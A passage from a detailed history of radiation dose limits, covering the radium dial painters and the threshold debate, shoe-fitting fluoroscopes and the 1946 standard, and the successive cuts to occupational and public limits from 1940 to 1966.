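Deaths from most other causes were about as common as expected. Among 1,235 women who started work before 1930, there were 529 deaths where 461 were expected. Excluding those who had radium cancers, there were 455 deaths where 460 were expected. Leukaemia was no more common than usual. The exception was breast cancer, which caused 26 deaths in one group of dial painters where 16 were expected. The cause of this excess is still unclear. It also appeared in women who began after 1930 and took in far less radium,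 which suggests that swallowed radium was not responsible. Gamma rays from the pots of paint on their desks could have been the cause, and a limit on radium inside the body does not protect against those.

Some of the earliest painters died before anyone could measure the radium in their bodies, and the files list another 21 bone sarcomas among people who were never measured. The intakes are also estimates, calculated from what was left in the body about forty years later. *Bone sarcoma in humans induced by radium*, a later paper by Rowland, reports rechecking every measured case and changing many of the doses. People with small burdens had lost radium faster than the Elgin formula predicts, so an intake once listed as 10 micrograms became about 24. This correction strengthens the case for the limit, since the healthy people had taken in more radium than previously estimated.

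The NCRP has since studied the dial workers again as part of its Million Person Study. Coursey cites a recent review for that project in which Martinez and colleagues re-examined the early workers' doses with modern methods.

### Evans's threshold and the objection to it

Evans concluded that a dose of radium below about 10 gray to the skeleton does not cause cancer within a human lifetime. In 1974 he listed 503 people below that dose with no radium cancers, and 67 people above it with 19 radium cancers. He called this dose a "practical threshold". He thought tumours take longer to appear as the dose falls, so at a low enough dose a person dies of something else first.

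The claim also affected the limits for other radioactive substances. Nobody had comparable human data for plutonium or strontium-90, so specialists compared each of them with radium in animals and applied the ratio to people. If plutonium was ten times as toxic as radium in dogs, for instance, its limit would be a tenth of radium's. Any mistake about radium would therefore carry over to the limits for the nuclear industry.

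John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at the government's Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, attacked the threshold before a US Senate subcommittee. Gofman and Tamplin (1969), in *Studies of Radium-Exposed Humans*, asked how many cancers a straight-line relationship between dose and risk would predict among people with little radium. They combined Evans's 269 cases with 264 from Argonne, and estimated the slope of the line from the people who still held 1 to 10 micrograms. In Evans's series 14 of those 40 people had cancer. With 5.5 micrograms as the typical burden, this gives:

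14 ÷ 40 ÷ 5.5 = 0.064 cancers per person per microgram.

The Argonne series gave 0.062, so they used 0.063. There were 182 people with 0.01 to 0.1 micrograms, and for them the prediction is:

182 × 0.063 × 0.055 = 0.63 cancers.

If the expected number is 0.63, the chance of seeing none is about 53%. Gofman and Tamplin gave it as 37%, using a rougher method that understates it. The table shows their figures for the lower burdens and extends the calculation to the higher ones.

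| Radium still in the body (micrograms) | People | Cancers predicted by a straight line | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.001 | 65 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 182 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 94 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 1 to 10 | 81 | 28 | 28 |

The last row matches because the slope came from it. Finding no cancers below 0.1 micrograms is expected whether or not a threshold exists. If the line is right, researchers would have needed about 870 people in the third row for the chance of finding none to fall below 5%. The group just above the limit had six cancers where the line predicts 3.3, but that difference could easily be chance.

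Gofman and Tamplin also questioned the second safety margin. If a worker takes in enough radium to have 0.1 microgram in the body at first, perhaps 0.005 microgram will remain decades later. That worker should therefore be compared with the people in the second row, for whom the straight line predicts about one thirtieth of a cancer in total. Researchers would have needed over 8,000 people in that row to learn anything from it.

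Evans replied that his critics had never checked whether a straight line fitted the data, and that when he tested a later version of their line, the odds against such a poor fit arising by chance were more than 200 million to one. A straight line does fit badly at high burdens. At 55 micrograms it predicts 3.5 cancers per person, whereas three of the fourteen people with burdens of 10 to 100 micrograms had cancer. But the risk at 0.1 micrograms can't be inferred from that poor fit.

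Much of the disagreement came from asking about two different dose levels. S. G. Goss, whose 1970 analysis Rowland summarises, tested the region just below Evans's threshold, where there was more evidence. A straight line predicted 3.4 tumours among 406 people with less than 12 gray, and there were none, a result with a probability of 3.1% if the line were correct. Adding the Argonne cases and lowering the dose ceiling reduced the probability to 1.9%. Goss did not think this was low enough to reject the straight line. It would be by the usual 5% standard, but not by the 1% standard that Gofman and Tamplin had argued for in matters of public health. Goss also calculated that a worker who built up to 0.1 microgram over fifty years would receive about 1.4 gray, around a seventh of Evans's threshold.

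Later analyses supported Evans more on the shape of the curve than on the threshold. In 1994 Rowland found that the risk of bone sarcoma in female dial workers rose roughly as intake to the power of 3.15, so a tenth of the intake carried about 1/1,400 of the risk. A model with a threshold at 79 micrograms also fitted the data, and he concluded that a threshold was as good a hypothesis as any other.

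However, the shape depends on whom researchers include. In 1983 he and his colleagues studied 1,468 women with 42 bone sarcomas and found that a curve fitted best. They then removed everyone who had died within two years of being measured, because some of these women had come to the laboratory only after they became ill. That left 1,257 women with 13 sarcomas, and a straight line fitted as well as the curve.

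Evans's figure of 10 gray is not exactly right either. The Argonne series included a tumour at about 4.5 gray by the dose estimates of the time, and the revised tables list a head carcinoma at 8.6 gray from radium-226. Rowland plotted the time each bone sarcoma took to appear against the person's intake, and the plot does not support Evans's explanation, the idea of a practical threshold.

The evidence is strong that the risk of bone sarcoma falls much faster than the dose. Data from atomic-bomb survivors support this. Among about 80,000 survivors, researchers found 19 bone sarcomas and estimated a threshold of 0.85 gray, with an uncertainty range of 0.12 to 1.85. Gofman and Tamplin were nevertheless right that the radium cases could not show that 0.1 microgram is harmless. The risk at that level is too small to detect in the number of people available, which is a good reason to keep a limit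 but does not prove a threshold.

### Why nobody lowered it

The 1941 committee had measurements of the radium in each person, not estimates like Mutscheller's, and most of those people had had it in their bodies for over fifteen years. Bone sarcomas can appear within five years, so by 1941 many of the victims had already fallen ill.

Even so, the committee was unaware of much of the harm. By 1941, doctors had diagnosed only one of the 37 head carcinomas in Rowland's lists, because these cancers take at least nineteen years to appear and often more than forty. The lowest burden known to go with injury was 1.2 micrograms in 1941, but by the 1960s Argonne had found a cancer in someone with 0.45, which is within the range where people had looked healthy to the committee.

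So the limit stayed in place despite a new type of cancer and a large drop in the lowest burden known to cause harm, mainly because the committee had set a wide safety margin. That margin shrank from twelvefold to about four and a half, though the rapid loss of radium in the first weeks added to it. If the committee had chosen 0.5 micrograms, the highest burden without symptoms, its successors would probably have had to cut the limit within twenty-five years.

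The limit was also never seriously tested. No one who entered dial painting after 1925 is known to have developed a radium cancer, but the limit was not set until some fifteen years later. Painters had already stopped pointing brushes with their lips, which removed most of the exposure at almost no cost. Researchers found no high intakes among the workers they measured from the 1940s and early 1950s. Their health is therefore good evidence that the change in working practice protected them, but it would probably have been much the same if the committee had chosen a limit two or three times as high.

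## Shoe-fitting fluoroscopes and the 1946 exposure standard

Committees wrote the limits of the 1930s and early 1940s for workers exposed to radiation. Meanwhile, thousands of shoe shops were X-raying the feet of their customers, many of them children, and no American standard covered the practice until 1946. Most of the machines that inspectors then tested gave more radiation than the new standard allowed. American states eventually banned the machines instead of tightening the limit.

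### The machine and its purpose

A shoe-fitting fluoroscope was a wooden cabinet about 1.2 metres tall with an X-ray tube in its base. Customers wearing the new shoes put their feet into an opening near the floor. X-rays passed up through the feet to a fluorescent screen, and three people at once could look down through viewing ports at the bones and the outline of the shoe. *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, from the museum collection of Oak Ridge Associated Universities, describes a typical unit. The tube ran at 50 kilovolts, with only 1 millimetre of aluminium between it and the customer's feet. A push-button timer could be set from 5 to 45 seconds, and the most common setting was 20. Some machines had three intensities, with the strongest for men and the weakest for children.

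The Boston doctor Jacob Lowe built an early version of the shoe-fitting fluoroscope during the First World War to examine injured soldiers without removing their boots. In 1920 he showed a model for shops at a shoe retailers' convention. It cost $900, a large sum for a shop. By the early 1950s there were about 10,000 machines in the United States, 3,000 in Britain and 1,000 in Canada.

Lowe's patent application promised that merchants could assure customers they would never need to wear ill-fitting shoes. But according to Wisconsin 101, a history project on objects from the state where the leading American manufacturer was based, articles in the shoe trade press seldom claimed that the machine improved the fit. The image showed the foot only from above. The articles recommended using the machine to back up the salesman's advice and steer customers towards more expensive shoes. Smithsonian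 magazine's *Here's Looking at You, Kids* quotes O. C. Hartridge, founder of the British manufacturer Pedoscope, who wrote in 1937 that when customers insisted on the wrong shoes, the machine "puts the onus on them".

### Early objections

The first public dispute concerned shop staff. *When x-rays were all the rage, a trip to the shoe store* (Marsh, 2020) describes letters exchanged in *The Times* of London in 1925. Christina Jordan, the wife of a pioneer of X-ray diagnosis, warned that shop assistants were receiving dangerous amounts of radiation. Charles Baber, a shoe retailer, replied that he had used a machine since 1921 and had seen no harm to himself or his employees. The manufacturer's representative added that the National Physical Laboratory had tested and certified the machine, and that this "should be conclusive evidence that there is no danger whatever".

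Baber's argument had the same weakness as Mutscheller's survey of X-ray staff, because four years without visible injury is little evidence against a risk of cancer. The certificate was no better as evidence, because although a laboratory could measure a machine's output in 1925, nobody knew what output was safe for a shop assistant over a working life.

In 1940, George Singer of the National Bureau of Standards' X-ray staff carried out a better investigation in Washington, measuring the radiation in and around machines at several local shops. According to Taylor's history for the Bureau, he found relatively high levels at the feet, much lower levels at a child's trunk and variable amounts of scattered radiation nearby. The Bureau's staff concluded that even the low exposure of the trunk was unjustified, because the picture showed only that there was a foot in a shoe. An orthopaedic physician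 and a podiatrist agreed. After Singer and his colleagues talked to the managers, all the shops stopped using their machines.

The Bureau later referred the matter to the NCRP and the American Medical Association. Its own earlier judgement had required only an estimate of how much the customer benefited, not a dose limit.

### The 1946 rule

In 1946 the American Standards Association, a private body that coordinated standards for industry, issued a safety code for industrial X-rays. Earlier injuries had shown the need for one. The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, reports that a fluoroscope in a Californian shipyard's first-aid station caused mutilating injuries to 57 workers between 1941 and 1943.

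The code's general limit was 0.1 r a day, which the NCRP had used since the 1930s. For feet in a shoe-fitting machine, the association adopted a "safe standard or tolerance dose" of 2 r per 5-second exposure and allowed a child no more than 12 exposures a year, for a total of up to 24 r.

It is unclear who sat on the committee or what evidence the 2 r figure was based on. According to a later National Bureau of Standards handbook, the association's X-ray committee used the basic limits of the NCRP and ICRP. If it did so in 1946, the nearest precedent was probably the 1934 American tolerance of 5 r a day for the fingers. A dose of 2 r to the feet would have looked modest by comparison. But the finger tolerance was meant for adults who handled radium at work, and it had no obvious bearing on children, whose bones were still growing.

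The rule also did not match how shops used the machines. It assumed 5-second exposures, but most shops used 20 seconds. A machine that only just complied would give 8 r in 20 seconds. If an inspector counted this as four exposures, a child who tried on three pairs of shoes would use up the year's allowance in one visit, and the next shop would have no way of knowing that.

### What the surveys found

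Investigators in Detroit carried out the first systematic survey two years after the rule and measured between 16 and 75 r a minute at the position of the feet. Marsh reports that the survey covered 43 machines, while *forty years of x ray vision in port angeles wa* (2018) reports 23, most of them in that range. According to the Henry Ford, only just over a fifth of the machines were in that range, so it may not describe the typical machine.

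The *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles on shoe-fitting fluoroscopes on 1 September 1949. In the first, Charles Williams of the Harvard School of Public Health reported that twelve machines in operation delivered between 0.5 and 5.8 r a second at the feet. The health physicist Dade Moeller later summarised other measurements from the late 1940s, which gave 7 to 14 r for a 20-second viewing. The table converts all of these figures to the same terms.

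| | r per minute | r in 5 seconds | r in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 limit | 24 | 2 | 8 |
| Detroit, 1948 | 16 to 75 | 1.3 to 6.3 | 5 to 25 |
| Williams, 1949 | 30 to 350 | 2.5 to 29 | 10 to 116 |
| Moeller's summary | 21 to 42 | 1.8 to 3.5 | 7 to 14 |

At the Detroit rates, an ordinary 20-second fitting gave about 5 to 25 r, compared with the 2 r that the rule allowed for one exposure. The weakest machines would have complied if the shop had set the timer to 5 seconds. All of Williams's readings were above the limit. Moeller noted that more than 60% of the machines inspected in this period failed to meet the limit.

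The variation in Williams's readings was as worrying as their average. The highest was nearly twelve times the lowest, and neither the customer nor the shop assistant could have told a high-dose machine from a low-dose one by looking at the cabinet.

The second article was by Louis Hempelmann, also of Harvard. *Baring the Sole* (2018), a blog post about a history of the machines, lists the dangers he described: damage to the skin and bone marrow, and interference with the growth of children's feet. A dose of about 300 r can disturb a child's growth. Williams's strongest machine would have delivered that dose in three 20-second viewings, but at Moeller's more typical rates it would have taken 21 to 43 viewings. Spreading them over several years would also have given the tissue time to recover.

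### The risks to customers and to shop staff

Customers were exposed only a few times a year, and each time the feet received a high dose and the rest of the body a much lower one. Feet are fairly resistant to cancer from radiation, so the dose to the trunk probably mattered more. Moeller put the dose to the pelvis at 30 to 170 millirem (0.3 to 1.7 millisieverts) per viewing. A person receives the same dose from natural background radiation in about six weeks to eight months.

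If the whole body had received that dose, each viewing would have carried a risk of fatal cancer between 1 in 83,000 and 1 in 15,000, based on the ICRP's 1990 estimate of 4% per sievert. The true dose to most organs was lower, but the estimate was for adults, and children are perhaps twice as sensitive. Without adjusting for either difference, one viewing each for a million children would eventually cause between 12 and 68 extra cancer deaths. Nobody could detect that increase among the about 200,000 cancer deaths expected anyway.

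Shop staff stood near the machine every working day and received the radiation it scattered into the room. ORAU cites measurements published by H. Bavley in 1950 that averaged 114 milliroentgens an hour 5 feet in front of the cabinet. Williams found more than 100 milliroentgens an hour at 10 feet. At either rate, a person would reach the general daily limit of 0.1 r (100 milliroentgens) in under an hour.

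But the machine ran for only a few seconds at a time. An assistant who used it for 20 seconds, 20 times a day, six days a week, would have it on for 40 minutes a week. At Bavley's average, the assistant would receive 76 milliroentgens a week, about a quarter of the NCRP's 1949 limit of 300. Investigators who monitored American shop staff at about this time found a maximum of 95 milliroentgens a week and an average of 7. Most staff were therefore well within the period's limit for radiation workers, though the highest readings would exceed today's limit.

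Their hands were in more danger, because many assistants reached into the beam to squeeze the shoe during a fitting. Two seconds in the beam at the lowest Detroit rate would give a hand about half a roentgen (r), so an assistant who did this 10 to 20 times a day would receive 5 to 11 r. The shoe and foot would have absorbed some of the beam before it reached the hand, but at the higher rates an assistant could still have received many times the old finger tolerance of 5 r a day. One saleswoman who had used a machine 10 to 20 times a day for ten years developed dermatitis of the hands. Bavley reported that a woman who modeled shoes was burned so severely by the radiation that surgeons amputated her leg.

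ORAU found no reports of injured customers. *Squamous Cell Carcinoma (SCC) and Chronic Radiation Dermatitis Associated with Childhood Ionizing* (Yue, Lombardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest case, a 78-year-old woman with repeated skin cancers on both feet. At 13 and 14 she had played with the fluoroscope in a friend's family shop almost every day. The damaged skin ended abruptly at the ankle, which fits an exposure confined to the feet. At Moeller's rates, 200 viewings would have given her 1,400 to 2,800 r.

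Yue and colleagues thought the machine had probably contributed to the patient's cancer. But they had no measured dose, and the patient's skin was sensitive to sunlight, the main cause of this type of cancer. They found only two earlier cases in the literature of skin cancer of the foot linked to the machines. Even if X-rays caused all three, we can learn little from them about the risk to a child who had a few fittings a year. Shops kept no records that researchers could use to trace ordinary customers, so the lack of reported injuries is weak evidence that there were none.

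### A standard that manufacturers could advertise

New York State adopted requirements similar to the 1946 rule in 1948, and other states and large cities began to follow. The manufacturers feared having to meet a different standard in each place, so they asked the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body for workplace-health officials, for a uniform one. The Conference published its guidance in 1950.

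By then manufacturers were using the standards to sell their machines. An advertisement from the late 1940s, addressed to parents, described the latest Adrian machine as "built in full compliance with American Standards Association requirements". A script for radio commercials called the machine's seal of commendation from *Parents' Magazine* a symbol of safety. The British manufacturer had used its laboratory certificate in the same way in 1925.

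A machine complied if its output was below a certain figure, whether or not the child gained anything from the exposure. Once an official-sounding body had published a tolerance dose, a manufacturer could cite it to a worried parent without having to show that the picture was useful. The 1946 standard probably made the machines look more legitimate than they had in 1940, when the Bureau's staff asked what the exposure was for.

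The standard did help in one way, by giving inspectors a figure to test the machines against. Most of the machines failed, and that finding was more damaging than a general warning about X-rays would have been.

### Why the machines disappeared

By the early 1950s the American College of Surgeons, the American College of Radiology and the New York Academy of Medicine had all warned against continued use of the machines. The industrial hygienists who had written the uniform standard had also warned against it. The first legal restrictions made the machines harder for shops to use but did not ban them. Milwaukee, where the largest American manufacturer was based, regulated their operation and location in November 1950. The District of Columbia required a licensed physiotherapist to operate them, and Massachusetts later required a physician.

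In 1957, Pennsylvania became the first state to ban shoe-fitting fluoroscopes. Wisconsin 101 counts 34 states with bans by 1960, but Marsh reports that 17 states still allowed the machines in 1970, which would leave 33 with bans. According to Healio (2008), there was never a nationwide ban. Still, most American shops had given up their machines by the early 1960s, partly under pressure from insurance companies.

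In *Baring the Sole*, the main history of the machines, Duffin and Hayter (2000) regard the fluoroscope as chiefly a form of advertising, and connect its decline with a change in public feeling about radiation, from enthusiasm and trust to suspicion and fear. On this view, shops gave up the machines largely because X-ray cabinets had begun to put customers off. Britain and Canada offer some support for this, since Duffin and Hayter found no legislation against the machines in either country, yet only a few remained in use by 1970. Regulation probably sped up the decline in the United States, but its effect is hard to separate from that of changing attitudes, because the same medical warnings encouraged both.

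American manufacturers could probably have met a much stricter standard and kept selling, since British machines gave roughly a tenth of the radiation of American ones. Customers would then have received a smaller dose, but still for almost no benefit. A ban removed the risk entirely, and customers lost very little because an assistant could check the fit by hand. The ICRP later made this reasoning a general rule: any exposure, however small, must be justified by a benefit.

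## From a tolerable dose to an acceptable risk, 1940 to 1966

The committees that set limits in the 1930s and 1940s were looking for a dose the body could bear without harm. Geneticists already had evidence that, for inherited mutations, no such dose might exist. Between 1940 and 1966, the protection bodies cut the limit for workers twice, introduced a much lower limit for the public, and stopped describing doses within the limits as harmless. Neither cut followed the discovery of injuries among people who had stayed within the old limit.

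### Muller's fruit flies

In 1927 Hermann Muller, a geneticist at the University of Texas, reported that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. A mutation is a lasting change in a gene, and a parent can pass it to its offspring. Most mutations are hard to see because a normal gene from the other parent masks them. Muller avoided this problem by looking for lethal mutations on the X chromosome. A male fly has only one X, so a lethal mutation on it kills him.

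1. He X-rayed male flies and mated them with females from a special stock. One of each female's two X chromosomes carried a lethal gene and a visible marker, narrow eyes.
2. He picked out the narrow-eyed daughters, which had the marked X from their mother and an irradiated X from their father.
3. He bred each daughter in a separate bottle. Her sons with the marked X always died. Her sons with the irradiated X lived, unless the radiation had created a new lethal mutation on it.
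4. A bottle without any sons therefore revealed a new lethal mutation.

Heavy doses of radiation raised the mutation rate to about 150 times the natural one. Muller could not determine from his first experiments how the number of mutations depended on the dose, but by about 1930 his student Clarence Oliver and others had found that it was proportional to the dose over the range they tested.

The proportionality between dose and mutations is a serious problem for the idea of a tolerance dose. Suppose that 100 r causes ten mutations in a large group of flies. Then 10 r causes one, and 1 r given to ten such groups also causes one. A smaller dose makes mutations rarer but never rules them out, and spreading the same total dose over more individuals does not reduce the number of mutations. Doses also add up over a lifetime. A limit that prevents burns works equally well for ten workers or ten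 million, but the number of mutations depends as much on how many people are exposed as on the dose each person gets.

A worker who received the American limit of 0.1 r a day for 250 days a year, from age 18 to 30, would accumulate 300 r before having most of his or her children. The geneticists were giving flies doses of about that size.

In his 1946 Nobel lecture, Muller said there was "no escape from the conclusion that there is no threshold dose" (quoted in Klos and Rentetzi, *The Genesis of the Linear No-Threshold Hypothesis*, 2026). This was a reasonable extrapolation, but he overstated how firmly the experiments had established it. Most experimenters had used hundreds of roentgens, delivered quickly. In 1948 Curt Stern's group at the University of Rochester published one experiment in which mutations stayed proportional to dose down to 25 roentgens, and another in which about 50 roentgens,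 spread over three weeks, produced no clear increase. A decade later William Russell's group at Oak Ridge found that mice given a dose slowly had fewer mutations than mice given the same dose quickly.

### The wartime limits

The Manhattan Project kept the American limits of 0.1 r a day and 0.1 microgram of radium. Its scientists probably ran more biological experiments in two or three years than others had in the previous two or three decades, and the results broadly supported both limits. In a long series of experiments at the National Cancer Institute, mice that received about 0.11 r a day lived at least as long as unexposed mice.

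Experiments like these could detect anaemia, sterility or a much shorter life, but they were poor at detecting a small risk of cancer. If a dose gives one mouse in a hundred a tumour, a group of 100 mice will show no such tumours more than a third of the time.

The project did cut one limit because of new data. In 1944 it set a limit of 5 micrograms for plutonium in the body, which would give off about as much alpha energy as the permitted 0.1 microgram of radium. By 1945, animal experiments had shown that plutonium was more harmful than this comparison suggested, partly because it settles in different parts of the bone. The project reduced the limit to 1 microgram, and the plutonium plant at Hanford halved that. The revision took about a year because the evidence came from animals, so nobody had to wait for workers to fall ill.

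### The cut of 1949 and 1950

The American committee lowered the limit for external radiation to 0.3 r a week in 1949 and discussed the figure with British and Canadian specialists. The ICRP followed in London in July 1950. The National Bureau of Standards' *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1950) contains the full text, which resolves a question about the size of the cut.

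The old international limit of 0.2 r a day came to 1 r over a five-day week, measured at the surface of the body. The commission's new surface limit was 0.5 r a week, which it considered equivalent to 0.3 r in open air and to roughly 0.3 r at the blood-forming organs, assumed to lie 5 centimetres deep. Measured the same way, the limit was halved, which supports the lower estimate of about 300 millisieverts a year for the 1934 limit. The cut looks more than threefold only if one compares the old surface figure with the new one in open air.

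The commission explained that 1 r a week seemed "very close to the probable threshold for adverse effects", especially for high-energy radiation. This radiation penetrates deeper, so the same reading at the skin meant a larger dose to the bone marrow, and workers were exposed to more of it than before. Edward Condon, the Bureau's director, added in the preface that the older limits appeared to lack large enough safety factors, given new biological and genetic knowledge.

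The American committee gave different reasons for its cut. It expected many more people to work with radiation, and with more kinds of it, and it judged that industry could halve exposures at reasonable cost. It had no new evidence of injury at the old limit.

These explanations are partly compatible. Specialists knew by then about the excess of leukaemia among radiologists, and Muller had joined the American effort to revise the limits, so the biology had certainly made them more cautious. But neither body pointed to a study from which anyone could calculate 0.3 rather than 0.2 or 0.5, so feasibility probably decided how far they lowered the limit.

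The ICRP also described its limits as involving "a risk that is small compared to the other hazards of life". It strongly recommended reducing all exposures to "the lowest possible level", because the evidence was unsatisfactory and some effects were irreversible and cumulative. These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea, in the same text, of a threshold at about 1 r a week. If that threshold existed, nobody would gain from reducing exposure below the limit, which was already half that.

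The best explanation is that the numerical limit and the advice to go lower addressed different harms. The commission listed five groups of effects, including anaemia, cancer and genetic damage, but based the limit on injury to the blood-forming organs, for which a threshold was plausible. It advised going lower because of cancer and mutations, which might have no threshold. Readers who saw only the limit could easily miss this distinction.

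### "Permissible" instead of "tolerance"

The American committee tried out its 1949 report on specialists for five years before publishing it in 1954 as Handbook 59. The weekly limit stayed at 0.3 r, but the committee explained why it was abandoning the term "tolerance dose". According to *NBS Handbook 59 / NCRP Report 17 (1954)*, a set of notes on the handbook, the committee reasoned that a tolerance dose presupposes a threshold and so, strictly speaking, could not exist, because mutations seemed to have no threshold.

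The committee therefore assumed that any practical limit would carry some risk. It wanted that risk to be small enough for an average person to accept readily, about the same as the risk in ordinary jobs that don't involve radiation. It did not calculate either risk, and in 1954 it could hardly have done so. It recognised that cutting a limit by a factor of two, or even ten, would not justify a claim of absolute safety.

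The handbook defined a permissible dose as one not expected to cause appreciable injury, which a worker could still fairly read as a promise of safety. The new term probably changed the thinking of specialists more than that of workers. But the committee openly predicted that any future change to the permissible dose for young people's reproductive organs would be downward, and that dose was lowered within three years.

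### The Academy's 1956 report

By the mid-1950s, hydrogen bomb tests were spreading radioactive fallout around the world, and public argument about it was often heated. The US National Academy of Sciences asked a committee of geneticists to assess the danger. Its members included Muller and Gioacchino Failla, who led the NCRP's work on external radiation.

The committee reported in June 1956 that even very small doses could damage hereditary material, and that the harm to a population was roughly proportional to its total mutation rate. A mild mutation could eventually do as much harm as a severe one, because it would survive for more generations and affect more people.

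Its estimate of the damage went roughly as follows. About 2 million of the next 100 million American children would have a tangible defect of simple genetic origin, whatever happened. A dose of perhaps 40 r to every parent would double the mutation rate and, after many generations, double that number. An extra 10 r would therefore add a quarter as much:

2,000,000 × 10 ÷ 40 = 500,000 affected children per generation, eventually.

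About a tenth of these, or 50,000, would appear in the first generation. The committee thought the doubling dose could be anywhere from about 30 to 80 r, so its estimate was uncertain by more than a factor of two even if the rest of the reasoning was right.

The geneticists recommended that the average person receive no more than 10 r to the reproductive organs from man-made sources by age 30, and that no individual receive more than 50 r by that age. The Federal Radiation Council noted in its first report, in 1960, that these recommendations covered both workers and the population as a whole. At the recent rate of testing, fallout would contribute about 0.1 r over thirty years, while medical X-rays were already giving the average American about 3 r.

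The committee said that science alone could not determine how much radiation people should accept, because the decision also required weighing medical care, nuclear power and national defence. Its limit of 10 r was a compromise between estimated harm and what the country could achieve.

The next cut rested largely on fears of genetic damage that now look exaggerated. An early analysis suggested that the ratio of boys to girls had shifted among babies born to atomic-bomb survivors, but later work did not confirm this, and researchers have never demonstrated inherited damage from radiation in humans. The Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) reports that an Academy committee in 1990 put the doubling dose at 1 sievert (about 100 r), well above the 1956 estimate, which means the committee judged the genetic danger to be smaller.

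### The 1958 formula and the limit for the public

At 0.3 rem a week, a worker could receive 15 rem a year and pass the Academy's 50 r within about three and a half years. The ICRP and NCRP revised their limits between 1956 and 1958. The American version, in the NCRP's *Maximum Permissible Radiation Exposures to Man*, dated April 1958, limited the total dose a worker could have accumulated by age N:

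total = 5 × (N − 18) rem.

For a 30-year-old this is 5 × 12 = 60 rem (600 millisieverts), compared with 180 rem after twelve years at the previous limit. The dose in any 13 weeks could not exceed 3 rem, which limited the annual dose to 12 rem.

The formula gave much more protection to people who started young. A 30-year-old who had received 40 rem had 20 left and could receive 12 in the coming year. At 31, the permitted total would rise to 65 rem, leaving 13, so the worker could receive another 12. At 32, only 6 would remain, and after that the worker would be limited to 5 rem a year.

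A 30-year-old with no earlier exposure had all 60 rem available and could receive 12 rem a year, not far below the old limit of 15, for about eight and a half years before reaching the lifetime total, which would by then have grown to 103 rem. The averaging made sense for mutations, since an older worker would have fewer children still to come, but it made less sense for cancer if the risk depended on the total dose. The committee discouraged routine use of the full 12 rem and allowed it only where employers kept adequate records. Without evidence to the contrary, an employer had to assume that a new worker had already used up the whole allowance for his or her age.

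The NCRP made the change because it wanted to follow the trend of scientific opinion and expected the use of radiation to increase greatly. It stated that the change was not the result of "positive evidence of damage" at the old levels. It thought that waiting carried very little risk, and gave existing installations up to five years from January 1957 to comply. The scientific argument for this cut was clearer than for the other cut for workers, though it relied mostly on evidence from flies and mice.

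The same rules limited people just outside a controlled area to 0.5 rem a year, a tenth of the average allowed for workers. The American committee had first proposed a tenfold reduction in 1949, when it emphasised the greater sensitivity of children and the foetus. By 1958 its main concern was the number of people exposed, and it described the lower limit as a way to keep down the average dose to the population, not as a response to any specific injury to individuals. The committee kept the factor of ten when its reasoning changed, which suggests that the factor was more a convenient round number than a calculated one.

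Half a rem a year comes to 15 rem over thirty years, more than the Academy's average genetic limit of 10. The population's average would stay within that limit only if most people received much less than the few who lived next to a reactor. In 1960 the Federal Radiation Council therefore added a limit of 0.17 rem a year on the average dose to a population group, or about 5 rem over thirty years.

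### Leukaemia in the survivors, and Lewis's calculation

While geneticists worried about future generations, doctors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki were finding leukaemia in people the bombs had exposed directly. The first reports came out in 1952. The table gives the Hiroshima figures for 1950 to 1957 and the rough dose estimates that the United Nations committee on radiation published with them in 1958.

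| Distance from the explosion (metres) | Estimated dose (rem) | Survivors | Leukaemia cases | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,241 | 15 | 12,087 |
| 1,000 to 1,499 | 500 | 8,810 | 33 | 3,746 |
| 1,500 to 1,999 | 50 | 20,113 | 8 | 398 |
| 2,000 to 2,999 | 2 | 32,692 | 3 | 92 |
| 3,000 and over | 0 | 32,963 | 9 | 273 |

The increase in leukaemia close to the explosion is beyond doubt. The evidence on whether there is a threshold comes mostly from the third row. A straight line based on the two groups nearest the explosion predicts about 11 cases there, including those that would have occurred without the radiation. If 50 rem were harmless, about 4 would be expected, based on the rate among people more than 2 kilometres away. There were 8 cases, but nearly all of these people had suffered severe radiation sickness, so they had probably received far more than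 50 rem, and their cases are weak evidence about the effects of that dose.

Edward Lewis, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, argued in *Science* in May 1957 that a straight line was the best guide. He compared four groups:

- atomic-bomb survivors;
- British patients who had received X-ray treatment for arthritis of the spine;
- children whose thymus glands doctors had irradiated in infancy;
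- American radiologists.

For each group he divided the extra leukaemia cases by the dose and the years of observation. The results were all close to one or two cases per million people per rad per year.

The agreement was impressive because the groups differed in age, health and the way they had received their dose. At Lewis's upper figure, a worker who had accumulated 60 rem would face an extra leukaemia risk of about 120 in a million each year, twice the ordinary rate of about 60 in a million. Natural background radiation might account for roughly a tenth of all leukaemia.

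But the doses were uncertain, and Lewis's estimate for the radiologists was little more than an educated guess. Most of the people with leukaemia had received large doses, so his calculation could show that a straight line was compatible with the data, but not that the line continued down to a few rem. Specialists disagreed openly about whether it did. According to the Institute of Medicine, the UN committee judged in 1958 that the threshold and no-threshold models were equally valid. The next year, a committee of pathologists at the Academy objected that a good deal of experimental evidence favoured a curve, and hence presumably a threshold. Their advice about low doses was quite different from that of the Academy's geneticists.

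The Institute also credits Lewis with proposing the principle now called ALARA, citing material that Congress published in 1960. He may have argued for it effectively, but the ICRP had already recommended the lowest possible exposures in 1950, and in 1958 the NCRP called keeping doses "as low as practical" its long-standing philosophy.

### Alice Stewart's survey

The strongest evidence about small doses came unexpectedly from Alice Stewart, an Oxford physician who wanted to know why more British children were dying of leukaemia. Klos and Rentetzi count 1,416 deaths from childhood cancer from 1952 to 1955, the period she studied. Her team asked mothers of children who had died, and mothers of healthy children of the same age and sex, about their illnesses, diet and medical care, including X-rays during pregnancy.

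Stewart published her first results in *The Lancet* in 1956. Of 547 mothers whose children had died, 85 remembered having an abdominal X-ray while pregnant with that child. Of 547 mothers of healthy children, 45 did. The odds of an X-ray were therefore about twice as high for the children who had died. Later estimates put the dose to the foetus from such an examination at around 10 millisieverts, less than a worker could receive in four weeks under the limit in force in 1956.

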